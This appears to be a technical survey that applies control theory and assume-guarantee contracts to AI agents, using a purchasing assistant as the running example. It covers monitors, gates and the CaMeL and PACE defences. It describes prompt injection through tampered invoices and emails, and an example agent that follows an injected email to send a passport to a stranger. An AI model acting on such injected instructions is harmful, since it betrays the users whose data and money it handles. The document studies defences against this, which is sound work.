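When one component's output is the next one's input, the first component's guarantee, G₁, has to ensure that the second's assumption, A₂, holds. Contract theorists call this discharging the assumption. Shali, Heidema and colleagues (2022), in *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, call two contracts composable in series if A₂ allows every output that G₁ and the first component's own assumption, A₁, together permit. They prove that any two components meeting such contracts form a chain that meets a contract with the assumption A₁ and both guarantees. Separate teams can therefore build the two components, each working only to its own contract.

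*Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) extends this to networks and adds a contract for the whole system. A chain of n components requires n + 1 checks. For each component, the system's assumption and the guarantees of all earlier components must imply that component's assumption. In the final check, the system's assumption and all the components' guarantees must imply the system's guarantee.

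Suppose the office installs a stricter reader in the purchasing assistant. The reader replaces every tampered document with a blank page, which counts as clean. The office wants a contract for the whole assistant that assumes nothing about the documents and guarantees that no purchase costs more than 100 dollars.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | What discharges the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
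| Reader | none | the text y is clean | nothing to discharge |
| Model | the text v is clean | the proposal p is at most 100 | the reader's guarantee and the scaffold's rule v = y |
| Payment tool | the request r is at most 100 | the payment e is at most 100 | the model's guarantee and the scaffold's rule r = p |

The payment tool's guarantee is also the one the office wants for the whole assistant, so all four checks succeed. The checks depend on the scaffold passing values on unchanged and sending each request only once, which the developers can confirm by reading its code.

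The checks also find mismatches. Suppose the tool can add a delivery charge of up to 10 dollars, so that it guarantees only e ≤ r + 10. With r ≤ 100, this gives only e ≤ 110, so the last check fails. The developers could lower the model's limit to 90 dollars, if the model can meet it, or have the tool include the charge in its limit. *Behavioural contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2021) introduced an earlier, simpler kind of contract that could not express the guarantee e ≤ r + 10, because it restricts only outputs and this guarantee relates an output to an input.

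These checks compare contracts with each other and do not establish that any component meets its own. The reader's contract is the hardest to meet, because a reader that recognises every tampered document would be very difficult to build. The original reader passes tampered text on, but the chain is still valid if the reader's contract assumes clean documents. That assumption then becomes an assumption of the whole assistant, and the office has to ensure that its suppliers' documents are clean.

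### When components rely on each other

A chain starts with a component whose assumption concerns only the outside world. Agents that work together often include no such component. Suppose the office has two agents, and each approves a payment exactly when the other does. Let x be 1 if the first agent approves and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for the second agent. Each agent sets its own variable equal to the other's, so both impose the law x = y.

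Suppose the first agent's contract assumes y = 0 and guarantees x = 0, and the second agent's contract assumes x = 0 and guarantees y = 0. Both agents meet their contracts, and each guarantee discharges the other agent's assumption. Someone who applied the procedure for chains would conclude that neither agent ever approves a payment. But the behaviour of the connected system is {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, so both agents can approve a payment that neither has examined.

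When x = y = 1, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold without requiring anything. Together, the contracts establish only that x and y are both 0 or both 1.

Loops can also leave too few possible trajectories. In an example from Sharf and colleagues, one component guarantees y = d + u + 1, where d is an outside disturbance, and another guarantees u = y + 1. Substituting one into the other gives d = −2, but the first component's contract assumes that d is between −1 and 1, so no trajectory satisfies the assumption and both guarantees.

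A delay repairs the example with the two agents. Let each agent copy what the other decided one step earlier, and let both start at 0:

x(t + 1) = y(t), y(t + 1) = x(t), x(0) = y(0) = 0.

Both values are 0 at step 0, and if both are 0 at step t, the equations make both 0 at step t + 1. By induction they are 0 at every step. The repair needs both the delay and the start at 0. If both values start at 1, they stay at 1 forever even with the delay. Without the delay, the law x(t) = y(t) allows both values to jump to 1 at step 1 even if they start at 0.

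The developers can build the repair into the contract. The contract for the first agent becomes:

for every t, if y(s) = 0 at every step s < t, then x(t) = 0.

At t = 0 there are no earlier steps, so the contract requires x(0) = 0 unconditionally. At later steps it covers only agents that respond with a delay. The original agent, with the law x(t) = y(t), no longer meets its contract, because if y changes to 1 at step t, x changes at the same step. Checking that agent alone would therefore reveal the problem before anyone connected the two components.

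Sharf and colleagues give a general definition of such contracts, in which the assumption about a component's input at step k may depend on earlier inputs and on the component's own outputs up to step k − 1. In one of their examples, a self-driving car assumes only that a human driver will not change lanes while the two cars are side by side. Similarly, the payment tool could assume that the scaffold sends no new request until the tool has confirmed the last one.

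The theorem for loops has three main conditions. Every component must be causal, meaning that its outputs do not depend on future inputs. Every loop must contain at least one link with a delay, so that the values can be ordered with each depending only on earlier ones. Any history that has satisfied the assumption so far must have a continuation that also satisfies it. Components that meet their contracts then form a system that meets the combined contract.

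When the contracts consist of linear inequalities, a computer can check all this quickly. Sharf and colleagues tested this on a line of 99 vehicles following a leader, each with a control system and a physical system that rely on each other. Every vehicle had to stay at least two seconds behind the one in front and obey the speed limit. A laptop took under five minutes to check that the contracts for all 198 subsystems implied this.

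The induction works only for safety properties, because it rules out a first step at which some guarantee fails. A guarantee that something eventually happens doesn't fail at any particular step. Suppose each of two agents guarantees that it will eventually reply if the other eventually replies. If each waits for the other's message, both wait forever and neither has broken its contract. A deadline helps only if an agent can meet it without waiting for the other's message.

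### Decisions at the same moment

Agents that take turns have a built-in delay, since a language model can respond only to text that already exists. This delay may be missing when agents work in parallel, so two of them can both see that an invoice is unpaid and both pay it.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies decisions of this kind. In its first example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Suppose 1 means paying the invoice. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0 and nobody pays. But if the second agent is obliged to always choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

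In their contracts, each agent has an obligation and may assume that all the other agents keep theirs. This is circular in the same way as the contracts of the two approving agents. Adalat and colleagues make it sound by checking the obligations together instead of one at a time. They start with a finite model of the environment and add a monitor for each obligation. A computer then does the following:

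1. It starts with the set of all combined states and removes those in which somebody has already broken an obligation.
2. It looks in each remaining state for a non-empty list of permitted actions for every agent, such that every combination of permitted actions leads only to states still in the set.
3. It removes the states that have no such lists, and repeats the search until nothing changes.

The contract passes if the starting state remains in the final set and the obligations together imply the safety requirement. The circular soundness theorem then guarantees that the system stays safe as long as each agent chooses actions from its own list. The proof is again by induction over time, since the system starts in the final set and no permitted combination of actions leads out of it.

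In the two-agent example, the lists {0, 1} and {0} pass because both (0, 0) and (1, 0) are safe. The lists {0, 1} and {0, 1} fail because they also allow (1, 1), which is unsafe. The calculation does not require a delay between the agents, because it covers every combination of simultaneous actions.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner may rely on the holders' obligation not to leave, so it can enter doorways it would otherwise have to avoid. In three of the six environments, separate lists were impossible if every agent had to allow for anything the others might do.

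The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error in small worlds with a fixed list of actions, and were not language models. The method needs a finite model of the environment, and nobody has one for an office full of documents. It might apply to a narrow part of the assistant, such as the rules for which agent may call which payment tool in which state, because code can block a tool call whatever the model writes.

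### Quantities that add up

No guarantee on a single payment tool could limit the combined spending of all three to 100 dollars. Contracts can, if the developers divide the limit. Let eᵢ be the amount that tool i spends and bᵢ its budget. If each tool guarantees eᵢ ≤ bᵢ and the budgets satisfy b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 100, then

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≤ b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 100.

If three tools keep to budgets of 50, 30 and 20 dollars, together they spend at most 100 dollars. No tool has to assume anything about the others, so this limit also holds when they are connected in a loop. But every component that can spend money needs a budget. A subscription that the bank charges directly to the account would not count towards any of the three budgets, so it could take total spending above 100 dollars.

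Fixed budgets can leave money unused, because the tool with 20 dollars has to refuse a 30-dollar invoice even on a day when the others spend nothing. The developers could instead let the tools transfer money between their budgets. Let Sᵢ(t) be the amount that tool i still has at step t, which may never fall below zero. A transfer of 10 dollars lowers one balance by 10 and raises another by 10, so the total stays the same, and only payments to suppliers reduce it. Since the balances start at 100 dollars in total and never become negative, the tools can never spend more than 100 dollars together.

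The tools' combined spending stays within 100 dollars only if the connection between them doesn't create money. If the scaffold delivers the message about a 10-dollar transfer twice, one tool loses 10 dollars and another gains 20. The tools can now spend 110 dollars in total, even though none has spent more than its balance.

Willems gave this kind of accounting a general form in 1972 with the theory of dissipative systems. Such a system has a stored quantity S ≥ 0, which may grow only as fast as the surroundings supply it:

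S(t₂) ≤ S(t₁) + ∫ s(t) dt, with the integral from t₁ to t₂.

The function s is the supply rate. For a passive circuit, S is the stored energy and s is the electrical power that flows in, which is voltage times current at each connection to the outside. If an engineer joins two circuits at such a connection, the voltages are equal and the currents are opposite, so V₁ = V₂ and I₁ = −I₂. Therefore

V₁I₁ + V₂I₂ = 0,

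which means that the power leaving one circuit enters the other. When we add the inequalities for the two circuits, the power at the joint cancels. The total stored energy S₁ + S₂ can then grow only as fast as the outside world supplies power to the joined circuit, so the joined circuit is also passive.

Passive components form a passive system when connected because their energies add up and the connection creates no energy. Spera's forbidden capability does not add up this way, since two agents that each lack it can have it together.

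Budgets and dissipativity cover only some guarantees. Shali and colleagues object that supply rates are static, and that dissipativity ignores how a component's environment behaves over time, which can make a specification stricter than necessary. The tool with the 20-dollar budget is a small example. Sharf and colleagues go further, writing that dissipativity cannot be used for safety. That claim is too strong for a spending limit, where the quantity to limit is also the one that adds up. But it seems right for a requirement such as "never pay a supplier whose bank details changed this week", because no stored quantity corresponds to it.

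### Contract proposals for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 use contracts for AI agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) restates and extends a framework from earlier that year. A contract has preconditions on the starting state, invariants, policies on matters such as tool use and spending, and recovery actions. A single violation of a hard invariant or policy breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft one if it recovers within a set number of steps.

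For one agent to hand work to another, the framework sets four deterministic conditions:

- **Interface compatibility:** the second agent accepts every type of output the first can produce. This fails if the model writes "fifty dollars" and the payment tool expects a number.
- **Assumption discharge:** the first agent's results, together with a condition on the handoff itself, imply the second agent's preconditions.
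- **Governance consistency:** the first agent's policies allow nothing that the second agent's policies prohibit.
- **Recovery independence:** after the first agent has recovered from a violation, its state still satisfies the second agent's preconditions.

Assumption discharge is the rule for chains. Recovery independence is a useful addition, because developers tend to write contracts for normal operation. For example, the reader normally outputs clean text, but if it fails on a damaged file, it might recover by passing the raw document to the model unfiltered. A fifth condition, on statistical independence, is needed only to calculate probabilities.

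The framework evaluates every step separately from the steps before it. A limit on total spending therefore works only if the running total is part of the state. The extended version covers only networks without loops, so it does not apply to cases like the two approving agents.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrange contracts by when the necessary information becomes available. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

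The user layer checks the robot's plan before it moves. It assumes that the request comes from an authorised person, and it guarantees that the plan follows the request and the rules. The operational layer assumes that the plan meets this guarantee and uses sensors to decide whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to one room because a medical procedure is under way there, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer assumes that the robot is operating in permitted conditions. It monitors the robot's movements, limits the force of the arm and stops the robot if necessary. If a layer cannot continue safely, it sends a signal upwards and the user layer makes a new plan.

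The layers form a chain in which each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. These guarantees hold only with certain probabilities, which raises further problems. Bensalem and colleagues argue convincingly that no single layer would be enough, because a check made before the robot moves cannot use later sensor readings. But they also count a single component that makes three checks at three times as a hidden version of their architecture. Their argument therefore shows that the checks must happen at different times, but gives weaker support for using three separate components. The purchasing assistant has no body to control, so it might need only two kinds of check, one on the proposed purchase and one on the state of the account just before payment.

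In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) divide a team's task into subtasks, each with a time limit and a required success rate. Any agent that achieves the rate can take on the subtask. They mention teams of language models as an application but tested the method on simple agents in grid-shaped worlds.

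| Proposal | What a component may assume | How developers check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | its preconditions hold at the start | they compare the contracts at each handoff | the guarantee no longer applies |
| Bensalem and colleagues | the request is authorised, or the previous layer's guarantee holds | they verify the user, and each layer checks its own guarantee | the system blocks the action, limits it, asks a person or makes a new plan |
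| Adalat and colleagues | all other agents keep their obligations | a computer checks all the obligations together on a finite model | the contract is rejected before use |
| Klukas and Neary | idle agents do not interfere, and only one subtask runs at a time | they take this as given | the method makes no provision for it |

If an agent in Klukas and Neary's method misses its success rate, it gets more training or another agent takes over the subtask. The rates are estimates from trial runs and not proven minimums. Running only one subtask at a time also avoids simultaneous decisions, but it makes the team slower.

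Each proposal rests on at least one assumption that no contract inside the system guarantees. For example, Adalat and colleagues assume an accurate model of the environment, and Bensalem and colleagues assume a reliable way to identify the user. The three-layer architecture also covers only one agent. The paper proposing it suggests that a version for several agents would need a further layer to trace every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. Without that layer, the user layer has no contract for what other agents write.

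Bensalem and colleagues also point out that an ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, however slightly. They propose contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This requires a measure of how far apart two behaviours are. Such measures exist for times and temperatures, but nobody has a satisfactory one for the meaning of text. If a tampered invoice gets past the reader, the model's contract therefore sets no limit on the proposal. The payment tool's assumption is much easier to protect, because ordinary code can compare a number with 100.

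## Adding a component that enforces the guarantee

A gate that enforces a limit of 100 dollars per payment is easy to write because the gate can read the amount. Suppose the office adds another rule that the assistant must pay nothing on a tampered document. The payment tool receives the amount but not the document, so it is unclear which gate, if any, could enforce this rule. Willems' view of control gives a way to find out, because it treats designing a gate as choosing what to connect to the existing system.

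### Control as connection

Engineers usually picture a controller as a small computer that reads sensors, does a calculation and drives a motor. Willems' counterexample is the device that closes a door automatically. It consists of a spring and a damper, and has no sensors or processor. Let θ be the opening angle of the door, F the force from the device and E the force from a person who pushes the door. If we neglect friction in the hinges, the door and the device obey the laws

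m₁ d²θ/dt² = F + E and m₂ d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + kθ = −F,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the door and the device, b is the damping and k is the stiffness of the spring. Without the device, a door that somebody has pushed would keep swinging at a constant speed. Adding the two laws eliminates F and gives

(m₁ + m₂) d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + kθ = E,

so once the person lets go and E is zero, the door returns to θ = 0.

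A door closer described as a computer with inputs and outputs would measure the door's angle, differentiate the measurement twice and output a force. Engineers avoid such controllers because differentiation amplifies noise, but a door closer does not have this problem. Willems concludes that connection is the basic idea of control, and that controllers with sensors are an important special case. The system to control, called the plant, has variables w that matter to the designer and variables c that a controller can share. The controller restricts c, and the connection passes this restriction on to w. The designer must choose a controller that leaves only acceptable trajectories of w.

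For the purchasing assistant, w is the pair of a document and a proposed payment, and c is whatever the gate can read.

### Which behaviours a controller can achieve

For linear systems whose laws do not change over time, Willems states exactly what a controller can achieve. Let B be the plant's behaviour, a set of pairs (w, c), and define

R = {w : (w, c) ∈ B for some c} and N = {w : (w, 0) ∈ B}.

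R is the realizable behaviour, which contains everything w can do when no controller restricts c. N is the hidden behaviour, which contains everything w can do while c stays at zero. Let K be a target behaviour that linear equations of the same kind describe. The implementability theorem says that some linear controller leaves exactly K if and only if

N ⊆ K ⊆ R.

The upper bound holds because connecting a controller only removes trajectories, so no controller can produce a trajectory of w outside R. The lower bound holds because c = 0 satisfies every law of the form C(d/dt)c = 0, so a linear controller cannot exclude c = 0, and every trajectory in N remains.

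Conversely, every target K between the two bounds is achievable. Let the controller allow c exactly when some w in K satisfies (w, c) ∈ B. Every w in K then remains, because K ⊆ R ensures that it has such a c. Now suppose that a trajectory w′ remains, paired with some c. Since the controller allows c, some w in K satisfies (w, c) ∈ B. The plant is linear, so (w′ − w, 0) is also in B, which means that w′ − w is in N and therefore in K. Then w′ is the sum of w and w′ − w, both in K, so w′ is in K too.

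In the door example, the lower bound depends heavily on which variables the controller shares. Let w consist of θ and E. The real device shares both the angle and the force F with the door. If both are zero, E must be zero too, so N contains only the closed door that nobody is pushing, and the lower bound is no obstacle. If the device instead shared only the force and were unaffected by the angle, N would contain every motion of the door without the device, including swinging at a constant speed after a push. No linear controller that shares only the force can rule out that motion.

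### The canonical controller

This proof subtracts one trajectory from another, which makes no sense for documents and payments. But the idea behind the hidden behaviour still applies, because a controller that restricts only c has to treat all trajectories with the same c alike. In a linear system, the trajectories with a given c are a shifted copy of N, so one comparison with N covers every c. In other systems, each value of c can have a different set of trajectories, so the designer has to check each value separately.

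Julius gives a construction that does this for behaviours of any kind. Let K now be the set of acceptable trajectories. The canonical controller allows the values

{c : every w with (w, c) ∈ B belongs to K},

where c ranges over the values that the plant can produce. In words, it allows a value of the shared variables only if every trajectory consistent with that value is acceptable.

No safe controller can leave more trajectories than the canonical controller. Suppose another controller allows some c and never lets an unacceptable trajectory through. Every w that goes with c remains after the connection, so every such w must be in K. The canonical controller therefore also allows c. So every safe controller with the same shared variables removes any acceptable trajectories that the canonical controller removes.

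A controller that removes every trajectory would be safe but useless, so Julius also considers problems with two limits, where one set contains the trajectories that must remain and a larger set contains those that may remain. A controller can meet both limits exactly when the canonical controller for the larger set keeps everything in the smaller one. The office can use this condition to check safety and usefulness together, for instance by requiring that the assistant can still pay 50 dollars for a clean invoice.

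Fong and colleagues use logic to derive the same set. They say that c ensures K if w is in K whenever the whole system can produce w and c together. The canonical controller allows c under the same condition. They call the set of all such c the universal solution to the control problem. In one of their examples, someone has to choose how many foxes to release so that, after a deadline, the number of rabbits stays within fixed bounds. The solution contains every number of foxes that ensures this.

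Their theory also has a compact way to state why this choice is the most permissive. For a set C of permitted values, let ◇C be the set of trajectories w that go with at least one value in C. Let □K be the set of values that ensure K. Then

◇C ⊆ K exactly when C ⊆ □K.

Both sides mean that if c is in C and (w, c) is in B, then w is in K. So a gate permitting the values in C is safe (the left side) exactly when all those values belong to □K (the right side). It follows that □K is itself a safe choice of C and contains every other safe choice.

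### Two gates for the same rule

Of the five pairs that the language model allows in the small example, three satisfy the rule "pay nothing on a tampered document":

K = {(clean, 0), (clean, 50), (tampered, 0)}.

Suppose for now that all clean documents come from the office's archive and all tampered ones from outside, so a document's source shows whether it was tampered with. The table gives the canonical controller for a gate that reads only the amount and for one that also reads the source.

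| Document | Proposed payment | Acceptable | Gate that reads only the amount | Gate that also reads the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | yes | allows | allows |
| clean | 50 | yes | blocks | allows |
| tampered | 0 | yes | allows | allows |
| tampered | 50 | no | blocks | blocks |
| tampered | 500 | no | blocks | blocks |

The first gate has to forbid an amount of 50, because that amount is consistent with both a clean and a tampered document, and one of these pairs is unacceptable. It also has to forbid 500, which leaves only 0. The assistant then never breaks the rule, but it never pays anyone either. Since this gate is the canonical controller, no program that reads only the amount could do better.

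The second gate keeps all three acceptable pairs, including the 50-dollar payment on a clean document. Both gates block a proposal by setting the executed amount to 0, as the earlier gate with the 100-dollar limit does.

A gate can therefore enforce a rule without blocking any acceptable run exactly when the information it receives distinguishes every acceptable run from every unacceptable one. If an acceptable run and an unacceptable run look the same to the gate, it must either allow both, which is unsafe, or block both. For the 100-dollar limit, seeing the amount is enough, because two runs with the same amount are either both within the limit or both above it.

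In principle, extra information never makes a gate worse, because the gate can ignore it. Julius proves this for a class of systems that includes linear systems, and also studies how few variables a controller can share and still succeed. That second problem matters for software too, because a gate that reads every document has to handle confidential data and is harder to build correctly.

The assumption about sources does not hold in practice, because real suppliers also send clean invoices. A clean invoice and a tampered one can then have the same source and the same amount, say 50 dollars, so the gate cannot distinguish them and has to block both. The office could accept this and approve suppliers' invoices by hand, or it could change the rule to one that the gate has enough information to enforce, such as "pay only what the office ordered, to the account on file". The gate then needs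 the order, the amount and the account number, but no information about whether anyone tampered with the invoice.

### Several monitors at once

A product usually needs more than one rule. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing these rules with monitors in the code around the model. Each monitor is an automaton that follows the events of a run and enforces one safety property. One might watch payments and another changes to files.

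Ng and colleagues state that the monitors together enforce all their properties if no two of them observe the same event. Developers can then check each monitor separately. If monitors share events, developers have to reason about the assumptions about the others that each monitor depends on, and in general the amount of verification work grows exponentially. For example, ten monitors with four states each have 40 states to check separately, but can have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states.

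As long as monitors only block events, sharing events does not make them less safe. Each property is about every run, and adding another monitor only removes possible runs, so the property still holds. But together the monitors may block all useful work. Suppose one monitor blocks payment until a manager has signed off the invoice, and another blocks the sign-off until the bank has confirmed the payment. The office can pay invoices under either rule alone. With both monitors running, neither event can come first, so the assistant never pays. Developers therefore need the more demanding check to find out whether the assistant can still do its work. They will probably need it often, because a single payment can fall under a budget monitor, a supplier monitor and a working-hours monitor.

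The proposal also includes gates on claims of success. The surrounding code doesn't accept an agent's word that a task is complete until it has checked something outside the model, for instance by rerunning a program's tests. In the purchasing assistant, it would mark an invoice as paid only after finding the payment in the bank's records. Ng and colleagues examined 12 public agent systems and found that 11 record the outputs of their tools, but only two document a gate of this kind, and one of those is a benchmark, not a product.

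They also reviewed 52 publicly reported safety incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that working controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm from 11, and they attributed only the remaining one mainly to the model's goals. These figures support the case for gates, but they rest on judgements about what would have happened if the controls had worked. They also leave out the legitimate actions that the same controls would have blocked, and the amount-only gate shows that this loss can be very large.

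### A proof with every tool call

A fixed rule can be stricter than necessary because whoever writes it has to allow for every situation in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids this by making the agent justify each action separately. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. The agent has to submit each tool call with a formal proof that the call respects the contract, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

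More precisely, let C be the condition that the contract imposes on the state of the system. For each tool there is a model D of the states that a call can lead to. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. It has to prove that for every state s that satisfies C and matches v,

D admits at least one state s′ after s, and every s′ that D admits satisfies C.

The second half is the canonical controller again, since it permits a call only if every outcome consistent with the available information is acceptable. The first half deals with calls that the model does not cover. Such a call has no outcomes in the model, so it would satisfy the second half vacuously, just as the empty set satisfies every guarantee.

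The main theorem says that C holds at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, including in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It has four assumptions:

1. If the checker accepts a proof, the proved statement is true.
2. The model of each tool includes every state that a permitted call can really reach, including through changes from outside during the call.
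3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and preserves C whenever it acts.
4. The Airlock follows its algorithm, and runs only the exact call whose proof it has checked.

The proof is by induction over the operations. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C. If an operation starts in such a state, then either the third assumption or an accepted proof ensures that every state the model admits also satisfies C. By the second assumption, the states the model admits include all those that can really occur. The operation therefore preserves C, so the next one also starts in a state that satisfies C.

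None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later follows an instruction in an email to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock rejects the first call because the hotel has no adequate rating and the second because the recipient is not the consulate. It does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

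The second assumption fails if the description of a tool leaves out something the tool can do. If the developers omitted the payment tool's 10-dollar delivery charge from its model, the agent could correctly prove that a payment of 100 dollars respects the limit, and the office would still overspend.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* needs two more assumptions to reach conclusions about the world and not just about the Airlock's records. The records must describe the world correctly throughout, and the contract's condition must be strong enough for the protection that the parties want. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the agent could then fulfil it by booking a useless trip. The paper separately assumes isolation, meaning that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Without this assumption, the developers would have to model everything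 the agent might do by other routes.

Among safe gates with the same tool models and the same view, the proof requirement is also the most permissive. A simpler gate might limit each of the three nights to 600 euros, which keeps the total below 2,000. It would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. The Airlock would accept all three bookings, provided the agent can prove that each one respects the budget.

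This flexibility depends on the agent finding the proofs, so a safe action can fail to run because the agent doesn't find a proof in time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often this would happen or how much useful work would still get done. Its definitions and proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. This supports the theorem but doesn't show that the design is practical. The work also covers only one agent under one contract.

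### Restricting where data can flow

Several other agent designs focus on prompt injection, in which somebody puts instructions to the model into a document, web page or email, as in the tampered invoice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design called CaMeL, which uses two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted documents but cannot call any tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

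In the purchasing assistant, the first model might plan to extract the amount from an invoice and then pay it. A tampered invoice could not add a new step to this plan, such as emailing the office's bank details to a stranger. It could still supply a false amount, which the plan would use as data, so the policy has to check the amount too. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. It would probably have more trouble with requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the planner cannot know the steps without reading the email.

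*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a check before installation may not be enough. Suppose a developer offers an add-on that sends emails. Its code always calls the same function, and a text in ordinary language tells the model what to write. A harmless version of the text gives a fixed template, while a malicious one tells the model to copy a password into the email. If the reviewer's evidence is the same for both versions, a sound reviewer has to restrict both. The amount-only gate has the same problem, except that it lacks information about the document rather than the add-on. A gate that runs immediately before a tool call can read the actual arguments, the user's request and the recorded sources of the data, and can still stop the call.

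PACE makes two checks at this point. The first looks for a path from an untrusted source or a secret to an unsafe effect. The gate cannot undo past calls, so it can only cut a path at the proposed call. For arguments that the model chose, this usually means blocking the call. The second check compares the call's effects with permissions that PACE derives from the user's authenticated request. Model-generated text cannot create or extend these permissions.

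The two checks correspond roughly to the two ways of handling suppliers' invoices. If the developers label payments as unsafe, the first check blocks a 50-dollar payment whose amount came from a supplier's invoice, even if the invoice is genuine. The second check allows the payment if the office asked for it. Requiring both is safer but makes the assistant less useful.

Li and colleagues therefore describe two configurations. Their theorems apply to the certified one, in which the final call must pass both checks. The other can restore a call that the first check blocked if the user's request authorises it, and can repair a call without rechecking it. Even the certified configuration covers only the paths and effects included in the developers' tool descriptions. Its search for copied secrets recognises a fixed list of encodings, so it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated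 or split into pieces.

All the experiments used the second, more lenient configuration. On eight benchmarks with three model families, it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents using it scored at most three points lower on ordinary tasks than agents without a defence. In a smaller test, attackers who adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets that lay outside the user's permissions.

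These results suggest that a gate can stop many attacks with little loss of usefulness if it has the right information. In a comparison of 1,167 cases with different parts of the system switched off, most of the security came from checking effects against the user's request. Refusals stayed low mainly because of the adjustments that restore or repair calls. The certified configuration omits those adjustments, so it would probably lose more than three points of usefulness, but the experiments did not measure this.

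## Guarantees that hold only with a given probability

The gate's limit of 100 dollars holds in every run, but such a guarantee is rarely possible for a language model. A model that samples its replies can produce almost any text with some small probability, so the condition B ⊆ P in the preservation theorem fails for nearly every useful property P, even if violations are extremely rare.

Developers can still guarantee a rate, for example that the model proposes more than 100 dollars for at most 0.1% of documents. An office that processes 1,000 documents a year should then expect up to one violation a year. A rate describes many runs together, like the mean response time of a tool, so it can change when a connection changes which runs occur.

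### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model handles every clean document correctly and fails on every tampered one. If 1% of the test documents are tampered, it passes 99% of the tests. In the product, a partner supplies documents of which 30% are tampered, and the same model handles only 70% of cases correctly. In general, if q is the share of tampered documents, c the pass rate on clean documents and t the pass rate on tampered ones, the overall pass rate is

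(1 − q)c + qt.

Here c = 1 and t = 0, so the pass rate is 1 − q.

Another model might fail at random on 1% of all documents, whether clean or tampered. It would get the same test score but keep that score in the product.

| Model | Clean documents | Tampered documents | Tests (1% tampered) | Product (30% tampered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on every tampered document | 100% | 0% | 99% | 70% |
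| Fails at random | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The developers can't distinguish these models by their overall score, but they can by scoring clean and tampered documents separately. They can then calculate the pass rate for any mix of the two. This works only if they know which kinds of document matter and the documents within each kind stay similar.

Without separate scores, developers can still bound the failure rate if they know how far the mix of documents can shift. If no document is more than k times as common in the product as in the tests, the failure rate is at most k times the rate in the tests. In the example, tampered documents became 30 times as common, and the failure rate rose from 1% to 30%, the most this bound allows. But an attacker who controls the documents can send only tampered ones, and the model then fails every time.

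### Leaving some events without a probability

Willems' *Open Stochastic Systems* extends the behavioural theory to random systems. It defines a stochastic system as a triple (W, E, Pr), where W is the set of conceivable outcomes, E is a collection of subsets of W called events, and Pr gives each event a probability. This is the standard definition of a probability space, but textbooks usually let E contain practically every subset of W, while Willems deliberately leaves many out. The excluded subsets have no probability, which is different from having probability zero.

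Willems' main example is a resistor with thermal noise. Its law is

V = RI + ε,

where ε is a random voltage with a normal distribution, mean zero and standard deviation σ. The events are statements about V − RI. For instance, the voltage lies within σ of RI with probability 68%. "The current exceeds 1 ampere" is not an event, because the current also depends on what an engineer connects to the resistor.

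Let R be 10 ohms and σ be 0.5 volts, which is far more noise than a real resistor has. If the engineer connects an ideal 9-volt battery, the current is (9 − ε)/10 amperes. It exceeds 1 ampere when ε is below −1 volt, which has a probability of 2.3%. With a 12-volt battery, the current exceeds 1 ampere when ε is below 2 volts, which has a probability of more than 99.99%. The probability that the current exceeds 1 ampere is therefore defined only once a battery is connected, and it depends on the battery's voltage.

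The older, deterministic theory is a special case in which a system with behaviour B has only four events (B, its complement, the empty set and W), and B has probability 1. Stein and Samuelson (2024), in *A Categorical Treatment of Open Linear Systems*, describe Willems' systems as combining two kinds of uncertainty, random fluctuation and lack of information. A language model has both. Its sampling software draws each reply from a definite distribution once the prompt is fixed, but nothing in the model determines how often each prompt will arrive.

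Willems calls a system closed if practically every subset of W has a probability. Closed systems are almost impossible to connect to anything, because every event of the other system would need probability 0 or 1. A single test score such as "99% correct" comes from a closed description, which already includes the 1% share of tampered documents. If the connected system supplies 30% tampered documents, the two descriptions cannot both be true of the same system. Before connecting the two, the developers have to go back to a description of the model that does not specify this share.

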